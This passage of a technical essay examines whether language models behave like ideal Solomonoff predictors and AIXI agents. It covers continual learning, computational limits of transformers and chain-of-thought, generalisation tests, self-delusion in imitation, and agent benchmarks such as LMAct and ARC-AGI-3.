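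The best reply is that once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation and start from there next time. Each written token passes a result from the last layer back to the first, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps can build on one another. Reinforcement learning could also reward a model for writing explanations that help it later. Supporters of the argument answer that such an explanation is no easier to understand than the rest of the textbook, but this seems too strong, because models solve many problems with written reasoning that they can't solve in a single pass. Their own notes clearly help them with familiar concepts, but it is still open whether notes also help with concepts that are missing from the weights.

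Another reply is that a learner doesn't have to copy its teacher's method. The networks trained on coin tosses keep counts, and those trained on suffix trees match context-tree weighting without storing a weight for every tree. A transformer might likewise get better at Breakout in fewer steps than it would take to simulate another network's training. The argument rules out only that simulation, not other methods. But nobody has shown that a shorter method exists for learning something as rich as a new branch of mathematics.

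Other critics think the limit on steps comes from the standard transformer, not from imitation. A recurrent network with a very large memory could, in principle, store another network's weights and update them. Supporters agree that this is possible in principle but doubt that training would ever find such a solution.

It is also unclear how much new understanding most work requires. A programmer who had read two billion lines of code could probably finish most eight-hour tasks by recombining what she already knew. A model's success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that it can learn continually or that it would need to.

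### Long contexts full of new material

Tests with long contexts support part of the prediction. To use a long context, a model must first find the relevant passage. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a text and asked about it in different words, so that models couldn't find it by matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts but only 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their accuracy. These models are now old, but the results show that a model may be unable to use everything in its context.

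The tasks in *CL-bench* require more than finding a passage. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the full set with contexts, but only 0.9% of a 1,000-task subset with the contexts removed. So nearly all of its successes depended on the contexts, and a frozen model can learn at least some things that its weights don't contain.

The contexts average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000 at most, much shorter than a shelf of textbooks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), which reports these lengths, also found that twelve existing methods for making better use of the context brought only limited gains over giving the model the whole text. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version with images, charts and documents, distinguishes between finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. It treats the last as the hardest because a model has to combine what it has just learned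 and transfer it to new problems.

None of these tests isolates the effect of a long chain of new concepts, which is what the argument is about. A model might fail because the text is long, because the grading is strict, or because one unfamiliar idea depends on another. The linear algebra experiment would be more decisive, but it would be expensive, and traces of linear algebra are hard to remove from physics, statistics and computing texts. A cheaper version could use an invented subject in which every concept is defined by earlier ones. Experimenters would keep the length of the text constant and vary the number of concepts in the chain from two to perhaps fifty. They would then compare three versions of the same model: one that answers immediately, one that can write as much as it likes before answering, and one trained on the text until the concepts are in its weights. If the first two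 failed on long chains and the third succeeded, the argument would have passed a severe test. If the model that could write freely did as well as the trained one, the argument's central claim would be wrong.

### Learning from the context and learning in the weights

The third version of the model might do worse than expected, because a model often learns less from training on a new text than from having it in context. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues put the same invented facts either in a model's context or in extra training data (fine-tuning), then asked questions that required simple inferences. For example, if a text said that glips are heavier than dorns, the question might be whether dorns are lighter than glips. Models generally drew such inferences more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning.

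A likely reason is that fine-tuning only has to make the given sentences more probable. A sentence about glips can become more probable without changing what the model predicts after a mention of dorns. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use it to answer a question that mentions either one. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model work out the consequences of the facts in its context, then adding those consequences to the training data. Fine-tuning also handled some reversals well when the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge.

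In *New News* (2025), Core Francisco Park and colleagues found a similar gap using invented but plausible news and questions about its implications. Qwen 2.5 models answered much better with the news in the context than after ordinary fine-tuning on it. The gap narrowed when the models wrote questions and answers about the news and were then trained on them. But when the news came before these questions during training, the models learned far less. This is probably because they could read the answers in the context, so training did little to store them in the weights.

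So models are better at drawing conclusions from a few new facts when those facts are in the context than when they are trained into the weights, which counts against the idea that real understanding can only be in the weights. But the weights can hold far more, and using them saves the model from working everything out again for each token. These studies tested small amounts of new information, so they can't show which method would be better for a whole new subject.

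Updating the weights also creates problems that Solomonoff induction doesn't have. Many pieces of knowledge share the same weights, so learning one thing can damage another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network can also lose its ability to learn, even if its weights keep changing. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves.

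### Systems that change while in use

Test-time training changes a model's weights when it receives a problem. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested this on visual puzzles that each came with a few examples. For each puzzle, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on the examples and altered copies of them, had it answer, and then restored its original weights. The model solved 53% of a public test set, and the temporary training raised accuracy as much as sixfold compared with ordinary fine-tuned models. The model learned by changing its weights, but it didn't learn continually, because nothing carried over to the next puzzle.

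Newer systems update their weights as they read. At the end of 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues described a transformer that attends only to a limited stretch of recent text and trains some of its weights on all the text it reads. With 3 billion weights, it improved with longer contexts about as much as a transformer that attends to the whole text, and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at recalling specific details from far back, because the weights keep a compressed version of the text. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a faster method, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces a small set of weight changes for the language model.

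A model can also help choose its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues taught a model to rewrite a passage into notes and then train on them. Without the passage in its context, the original model answered 32.7% of questions about it correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes raised it to 47.0%. The model could learn online, but it got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it went through more of them, so it failed continual learning's requirement to keep what it had learned.

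Whether these systems are still GPT-style models depends on what changes. A frozen transformer with a notebook is still a GPT-style model, though the notebook and the program that searches it are part of the system that learns. Temporary training on a single problem can count as a longer way of computing one answer, since the original model is restored afterwards. A system that keeps its weight changes is different because it combines a network with a training algorithm that runs during use, so its successes don't show what the frozen network can learn. It handles experience more like context-tree weighting, which updates its counts with every bit, although context-tree weighting never overwrites an old count to make room for a new one.

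## Testing what a model can compute

Solomonoff induction gives every program as much time as it needs, but a GPT-style model does the same amount of work for each token, however hard it is to predict. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers to complete "the capital of France is" as it does to give the last digit of a long calculation. So a model may have learned the right rule and still not have enough steps to apply it.

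### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists n swaps, each exchanging two cups. The model must immediately output the ball's final position. A person would follow the ball through the swaps one at a time, which takes n steps. A transformer processes all the swaps at once, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence.

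William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that every yes-or-no question a transformer can answer in one pass is in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of components may grow only polynomially with the input's length, and each component computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which replaces each part of a transformer layer with a small circuit. The circuits for attention need majority votes because attention averages over many tokens.

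Following the ball under five cups is as hard as simulating any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. This follows from a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s. With four cups or fewer, a transformer can use shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers. Most experts believe that TC<sup>0</sup> doesn't contain the five-cup problem. If they are right, every transformer that answers immediately will get some lists wrong once the lists are long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives other examples, such as determining whether a network of one-way streets connects two places. But nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC<sup>0</sup> might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

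The theorem also doesn't imply that a particular model must fail at a particular length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 swaps to one overall rearrangement in ten rounds. If each round took four layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for about 17 million swaps, far more than its context can hold. If GPT-3 fails on a list of 100 swaps, the likely reason is that it didn't learn this method in training.

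The result depends on how precisely the network calculates. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow slowly with the length of the input, so that the network can count its tokens. With a fixed number of digits, a transformer falls into a smaller class without majority votes and can't determine whether a long row of coin tosses contains an odd number of heads. More digits don't seem to help beyond that point, since David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC<sup>0</sup> limit to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

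Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all tokens in parallel, which also makes them practical to train. They expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits.

### Written reasoning as extra computation

The five-cup problem becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each step then requires only the current position and the next swap. There are five positions and ten possible swaps, so a lookup table with 50 rows is enough for any number of swaps. A table that gave the final position directly would need 10<sup>1,000</sup> rows to cover every list of 1,000 swaps.

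A small lookup table can compute a great deal if it can store its results and read them again. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite table of instructions with an unlimited tape for storage. Even if every step of a language model were a table lookup, this wouldn't limit what the model could compute over many steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. For example, if the machine has moved right, right, then left, it is one cell to the right of its start. It was last there after its first move, so the transformer retrieves the symbol the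 machine wrote then.

How much this helps depends on the number of reasoning tokens.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About n | 1,000 | Any finite automaton, including the five-cup problem |
| About n<sup>2</sup> | 1,000,000 | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
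| Any polynomial in n | | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | | Anything a computer can compute |

These results assume a context that can grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also slightly change how the network rescales its numbers and use an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight equally over some tokens and ignores the rest. For the last row, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that uses ordinary attention instead. A real model has a finite context, so, like a laptop, it is a limited computer. More importantly, the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

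Reasoning tokens could also help by giving the model useful information, rather than by adding computation it needs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out that models improve even when the prompt only tells them to think step by step, or when the worked examples contain incorrect reasoning. Extra computation is a natural explanation for these improvements. But writing a row of dots gives a model only more parallel computation, because no result passes from one dot to the next.

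Reasoning models made long chains of written steps routine in 2025 and 2026. Their developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, and the models learn to write thousands of tokens before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its answers became much longer. The training probably also taught the model better methods, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of length alone. In a model as deep as GPT-3, up to 960,000 layers of computation can build on one another over a chain of 10,000 tokens, compared with 96 for an immediate answer. Limits proved for immediate answers therefore don't apply to such models, although a method that needs n<sup>2</sup> tokens would still be impractical for an input of 100,000 tokens.

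A network can also add steps by sending its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds, and with a logarithmic number of rounds they can do more. The five-cup problem suggests why, since combining 1,000 swaps in pairs takes about ten rounds, while following the ball in writing takes 1,000 tokens.

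### What happens outside the training range

Training may give a network a method that works only on familiar inputs, even when the network could compute the right answer. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Grégoire Delétang trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks and tested them on longer inputs than those in training. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages, such as correctly nested brackets, need a stack, which gives access only to the most recently stored item. Context-sensitive languages need a tape about as long as the input.

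The networks were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Transformers failed on the non-regular tasks and on some regular ones, including deciding whether a given symbol appears an even or odd number of times. LSTMs solved the regular tasks and some that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. More data and longer training often didn't help, even when a network fitted its training data perfectly. These were small networks that answered without written reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would do on the same tasks.

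*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test, in which the prompt breaks one of the rules that all the training strings followed. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the second rule, but the model can still satisfy the first by adding one a. The researchers tested several kinds of network on six such languages. Transformers did best on the context-free and context-sensitive languages, and LSTMs and Mamba models did best on the regular ones. These results are compatible with DeepMind's, because following one rule when the prompt has broken the other is a different skill from handling longer strings.

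The simplest of the six languages contains strings that start with b and have an even number of a's. The table shows how often each network's completed string had an even number of a's, for ordinary prompts and for prompts that wrongly started with a. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Network | Test loss | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that start with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |
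| Mamba | 0.274 | 63% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 50% |

The three networks had almost the same loss but followed the rule at very different rates. The transformer's results on the wrong prompts varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 46 percentage points) that some runs must have followed the rule nearly always and others almost never. Mészáros and colleagues used the best accuracy each run reached, so typical results may be worse.

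Keeping the remaining rule may not be the ideal response. Mészáros and colleagues propose that a rational predictor should continue with the simplest theory consistent with its training data, in the spirit of Solomonoff induction. They found some sign of this in a transformer trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, which learned the easier rule before the full language. But simplicity alone doesn't determine the answer, because a mixture might also include the hypothesis that a string which breaks one rule follows none. The training strings contain no evidence against that hypothesis, so the prediction depends on the prior.

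The same problem affects the transformers in *Learning Universal Predictors*, which matched context-tree weighting only on sequences as long as those in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length of 256, the transformers failed badly, while the LSTMs got gradually worse. Context-tree weighting works at any length because it keeps updating its counts the same way. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests the likely cause is how transformers represent position. Each token comes with a code for its position in the sequence, and the training data included no codes for positions after 256.

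The network's later predictions could be anything because training never tested them, just as a network trained only on nearly fair coins could predict anything after 30 heads in a row. Its predictions in such cases depend on its design and the training process. The failure doesn't show that the longer task needs more layers than the network has, since the LSTMs coped much better.

A network that closely matches the ideal predictor on familiar sequences may not have learned that predictor's method in a form that works elsewhere. To find out, experimenters have to test the network on longer sequences, sequences that break the rules, or new kinds of data.

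### Adding the cost of time to the ideal

Comparing a language model with an ideal that has unlimited time may be unfair, because every practical predictor has to finish. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin found a way to search through all programs that takes running time into account. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share of about 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the total time, and stops when one of them prints a correct solution. If a program A solves the problem in T<sub>A</sub> steps, the search takes at most about

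$$T\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A$$

steps. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps therefore takes about 2<sup>20</sup> × 1,000, or a billion, steps to find. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, this takes one second. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, it takes about 13 days, and for a 60-bit program about 37,000 years.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies the same idea to prediction by giving slower programs less weight. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>/t, instead of the 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> it gets in Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction gives a 20-bit program that takes a trillion steps about 1,000 times as much weight as a 30-bit program that takes 1,000 steps. The speed prior gives the faster program about a million times as much weight as the shorter one. Predictions from such a prior can be computed,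 but far too slowly to be practical.

Levin search also shows why a language model can't find its answers by blind search. If each of GPT-3's 350 billion operations per token counted as one step, Levin search with that many steps could find a 1,000-step program only if it were no longer than about 28 bits. To produce useful text in the time available, a model must already be strongly biased toward programs that are likely to work.

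### The argument that learning is about saving time

Achille and Soatto (2025) argue in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that reasoning models should learn to save time. If a system can check its answers to a task, it can eventually find the right one without training. It could prove a theorem by trying every possible proof, or find the best chess move by searching every line of play to the end. They compare a large model that relies on this kind of search to a "savant", because it gets the right answer without insight.

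Training can make the right method easier to find. Achille and Soatto prove that each bit training removes from a program's code halves the search time. For example, if the 20-bit program reuses familiar parts and training shortens its code to 5 bits, the search takes 32,000 steps instead of a billion. A prompt can have the same effect, and a hint that provides ten useful bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster.

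They apply the same idea to written reasoning by dividing the length of a chain by the probability that the model would produce it. For a 100-token solution that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, the result is 100,000 tokens. They advise dividing the time between several approaches rather than sampling one chain after another until one succeeds, because a few attempts may go on for an extremely long time.

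On this view, accuracy alone is a poor measure of progress, because more time or computation can raise it without improving understanding. Achille and Soatto would measure how much a system reduces its errors per unit of time or computation, and would subtract a penalty for time from its reward in training. By this standard, AIXI is the extreme case of brute force, while a lookup table is as fast as possible on the inputs it covers, so memorising can be a sensible choice. For example, an animal may do better with a few remembered facts about how feathers and stones fall than with exact physical laws that it can't apply in time.

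One of their conclusions is that if the training examples came from the universal distribution, learning from them would give almost no speed-up, because that distribution has a very short description. They infer that learning is useful because the world contains an enormous number of lasting facts, some of which come up much more often than others. Yet networks trained on the outputs of random programs do learn to predict new outputs in one fast pass. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the time needed to guess the right program and assumes that the program's running time stays the same. For example, a list of the first million prime numbers contains almost no information beyond a short program that prints it, but anyone who has the list doesn't need to run the program.

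Achille and Soatto's predictions about how much training data a model needs are also less certain than the theorem about search, because they depend on an assumed pattern in how much information one stretch of text contains about another. Using their value for ordinary language, they calculate that a model that writes 10,000-token chains needs about 100 million training tokens. They call this realistic for fine-tuning but a clear underestimate for training from scratch.

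### A sketch linking training to a limited Solomonoff induction

The speed prior and Levin search suggest that trained networks might approximate Solomonoff induction with limits on time and memory. In *Proof idea*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) sketches a six-step plan for how one might prove something like this. The plan is about how training selects weights, not how a finished model learns from its prompt. It starts from Bayesian learning over all possible weights, which gives every setting the same prior and keeps those that predict the data well.

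| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction with programs that output probabilities has a bounded total error | Close to textbook results |
| It still predicts well without long programs, if a short one fits the data | Bushnaq expects that a proof exists |
| It still predicts well with limits on time and memory, if some fast program predicts the data well | He expects the usual argument to work |
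| Changing the reference machine adds only a limited loss | He expects this to follow from known results |
| A transformer or recurrent network that reads its own output can act as such a limited computer | Existing proofs didn't meet his needs, so he worked on his own construction |
| Bayesian learning over the weights is therefore a limited form of Solomonoff induction | Follows if the other five hold |

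Bushnaq described the plan as an early sketch, and later reported having rough proofs of most parts. In his construction, some weights make the network behave like a general-purpose computer, and others store a program for it to run. A shorter program leaves more weights free to take any value, so more weight settings implement it. If every setting is equally likely, shorter programs are therefore more likely, as in the earlier example with switches.

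The first version of this construction uses at least 30,000 weights to store each bit of the program in a network as wide as GPT-3. At that rate, GPT-3's 175 billion weights could hold a program of at most about 700 kilobytes. Bushnaq thinks a much more efficient version is possible, but says he has no proof.

A commenter objected to the sketch's last step, citing Sterkenburg's point that the bound for mixtures holds for any prior, so it doesn't establish a connection with program length. Bushnaq replied that the construction provides the connection, because short programs correspond to more settings. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that it gives only an upper limit, because a network might have a simpler way to predict the data than simulating a computer and running a program on it. Bushnaq agreed that his original description of the relationship had been misleading.

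Even a complete proof would not cover ordinary training, which starts from one random setting of the weights and improves it in small steps rather than comparing all possible settings. Bushnaq calls this an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes little compute, but that claim is a conjecture, and any general version of it has a clear counterexample. Suppose a label depends on whether an odd number of heads occurs among some hidden subset of 100 coin tosses. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to identify the subset by solving linear equations, and a Bayesian learner would find it too. Gradient descent struggles because a guess that is wrong about even one coin predicts no better than chance, so the errors give almost no information about how to improve the guess. Bushnaq acknowledges that Bayesian learning can solve this problem where gradient descent fails.

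Critics add that the success of trained networks is weak evidence for the Bayesian version, since training and Bayesian learning may choose very different solutions. Training can reach only the solutions that it can get to by small improvements from its starting point, and these may be more complicated than the ones a Bayesian learner would prefer. One reply is that small steps can still build up good methods for deciding what to try next, and that these methods may eventually find solutions a direct local search would never reach. Nobody has proved either position for language models.

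Critics also doubt that program length is the right measure of simplicity for a neural network. A program that scrambles its input a million times is hardly longer than one that scrambles it once, but a circuit that does so may need about a million times as many components as one that scrambles it once. A network that answers in one pass is much more like a circuit than a program. Bushnaq claims a link with program length only for recurrent networks and for transformers that read their own output, and accepts the objection for other networks.

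## Testing whether a good predictor is a good agent

A model may have learned the right rule, have enough steps to apply it, and still act badly. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, while a pretrained language model estimates what comes next in a text. To turn such a model into an agent, people usually have it continue a record of someone acting. The model reads what has happened so far and predicts the next action, and a program carries that action out. Even if the records come from experts, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee expert play, because watching an expert act gives information that choosing an action yourself does not.

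### Seeing an action and choosing one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

The model predicts these records perfectly. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert never opens the wrong box. Suppose the model has to choose for itself. It follows its own predictions, so it picks each box half the time. If it picks box 1, that choice appears in its context just as an expert's would, and it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. The model treats its own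 guess as evidence about what an expert knew, an error Ortega and colleagues call a delusion.

The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, meaning an action that someone set without knowing the hidden state. Let θ be the hidden state, a the action and o the outcome. After watching an expert, the probability of θ is proportional to

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

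and after an intervention, which the notation do(a) marks, it is proportional to

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. This factor should be included when an expert chose a, but not when the model did.

A second example from the same paper shows how much damage the extra factor can do. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator who doesn't know which is best pulls machine 3 and wins nothing.

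| | Probability that machine 3 is best | Probability of pulling it next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the loss, treating the pull as an expert's choice | 33% | 27% |
| After the loss, treating the pull as an intervention | 8% | 14% |

With the wrong calculation, the imitator assigns machine 3 a higher probability of being best after choosing it and losing. The choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by six, and the loss divides them by only three. After ten losses in a row, the probability would be 99.6%.

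Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls with each calculation. When the imitator treated its pulls as an expert's, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine and won only five and seven of their twenty pulls. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine. Three runs are very few, but the same pattern follows from the arithmetic. Acting on the corrected probabilities is equivalent to Thompson sampling, the exploration method suggested for AIXI.

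More records of the same kind don't help, because the model already predicts them correctly. The error disappears if the records include everything the expert knew. In chess, for example, the board is visible, so an expert's move reveals nothing more about the position. Another remedy is to let the learner make its own choices during training and ask the expert at each point what they would have done. This requires an expert who can respond to the learner's mistakes, so a fixed collection of records isn't enough. Algorithm Distillation avoids the problem differently, by recording learners that couldn't see the goal either.

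The same error can occur in text. A doctor's letter might name pneumonia because the doctor has seen an X-ray that the letter doesn't mention. If a model writes such a letter without the X-ray, "pneumonia" may be a guess, but the model will write the rest as if a doctor had made the diagnosis. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to do little harm when the rest of the context is informative about the hidden facts, and a lot of harm when the context is ambiguous.

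AIXI avoids this mistake because the programs in its formula receive its actions as inputs instead of predicting them. An action therefore changes AIXI's beliefs only through what happens next.

### Expert demonstrations in the prompt

In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can learn to act from expert demonstrations in their context. They chose tasks that show the whole current state so that delusions about hidden information couldn't explain the results. Eight models from late 2024 read up to 512 complete episodes of expert play (as much as a million tokens) and then played 100 new episodes. The prompts didn't state the rules, and the models never saw their rewards.

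| Task | Best results |
|---|---|
| Walking to a target on a 10 × 10 grid | Most models largely solved it |
| Easy 7 × 7 crosswords | o1 and o1-preview solved most of them |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | The o1 models came close to the expert's score |
| Chess against a very weak program | Models almost always lost |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | About half the expert's score |
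| Phoenix, an Atari shooting game | No model beat random actions |

More demonstrations usually made little difference, with exceptions such as Google's Gemini models, which improved steadily on some versions of the grid task. On the cheetah task, more than two demonstrations made most models worse. In Phoenix, the models tended to repeat the same action, but holding down the fire button produces only one shot.

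As a control, the researchers gave each model one episode and then had it play the same episode. All but one of the models did well. They could look up an action in their context and copy it, as a lookup table built from the prompt would, but they often couldn't work out a policy for new positions.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* emphasises that models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but didn't play that way. Ruoss and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. A lookup table can play the game perfectly without being able to explain anything, and it needs at most 19,683 rows, one for each arrangement of noughts, crosses and blanks on the nine squares. Most of the models played worse than such a table would.

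Transformers can choose good chess moves, despite the chess result in *LMAct*. The 270-million-weight transformer trained to predict Stockfish's judgements had a tournament rating of about 2,300 without searching ahead. In *LMAct*, the general models played a version of Stockfish rated about 1,320, which the researchers had weakened further. The chess-trained transformer, though far smaller than those models, could probably have beaten that opponent easily. The general models knew a lot about chess, but neither that knowledge nor the demonstrations gave them the same skill.

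Ruoss and colleagues consider their scores a lower bound, because a different prompt might have worked better. They also replaced any illegal or wrongly formatted action with a random legal one. The 2026 review nevertheless concludes that better reasoning and alignment had not removed the problem, and calls performance on interactive tasks brittle as of early 2026. Results on another benchmark soon suggested that this judgement no longer held for the strongest models.

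### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal, and then reach it. Remembered rules therefore help much less than they would in chess. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed that level.

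When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models could hardly play the games. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC Prize's revised paper of April reports a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7% in September with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back to the game.

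ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between actions, it carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI showed why this matters in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It complained that the official harness at the time discarded all private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates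 that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

Astra's two scores therefore differ mainly because the Provider Adapter retains more of the history. AIXI always keeps its complete history, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the theory's conditions for an agent. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can judge which discoveries it will need later. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

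But the Provider Adapter supplies neither the rules of the games nor a search program. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, so Astra's result probably also required a better model, although the two scores come from different sets of games. It is less clear how much better the model had to be. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for the older Claude Opus 5 with the company's own software, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right, the official scores greatly understated what earlier models could do with more support.

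Later models have matched Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The list has no column for the harness, so these figures don't show how the models would score with only their own notes.

The same list shows that skill at solving puzzles and skill at acting in an unfamiliar game don't always go together. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 present puzzles instead of games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them as tests of passive intelligence.

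| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves nearly all of the puzzles in the first test but makes almost no progress in the games. Its ability to find a rule in examples someone else chose doesn't enable it to find one by choosing its own experiments. Its low score in the games may have other causes, since they also take many more steps and the scoring penalizes wasted actions.

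With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept notes on the games' mechanics in a compact notation of its own, such as a turn number followed by the player's coordinates and direction. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver, a model of moving guards, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Unlike AIXI, which includes search in its definition, Astra wrote a search program when a game required one.

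ARC Prize cautions that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed, deterministic rules and clear goals. If a button moves a block to the left once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single trial can be enough to learn the rule. A slot machine player, by contrast, has to keep testing because one loss is weak evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that some models can discover rules by acting, but it hardly tests whether they avoid delusions when the evidence is noisy and important facts are hidden.

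### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so its scores can't show how much each contributed. The difference between the first two is clear from how they change the weights. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights φ after an attempt at a task is

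$$\Delta\varphi\;\propto\;(R-b)\,\nabla_{\varphi}\sum_t\log\pi_{\varphi}(a_t\mid h_t),$$

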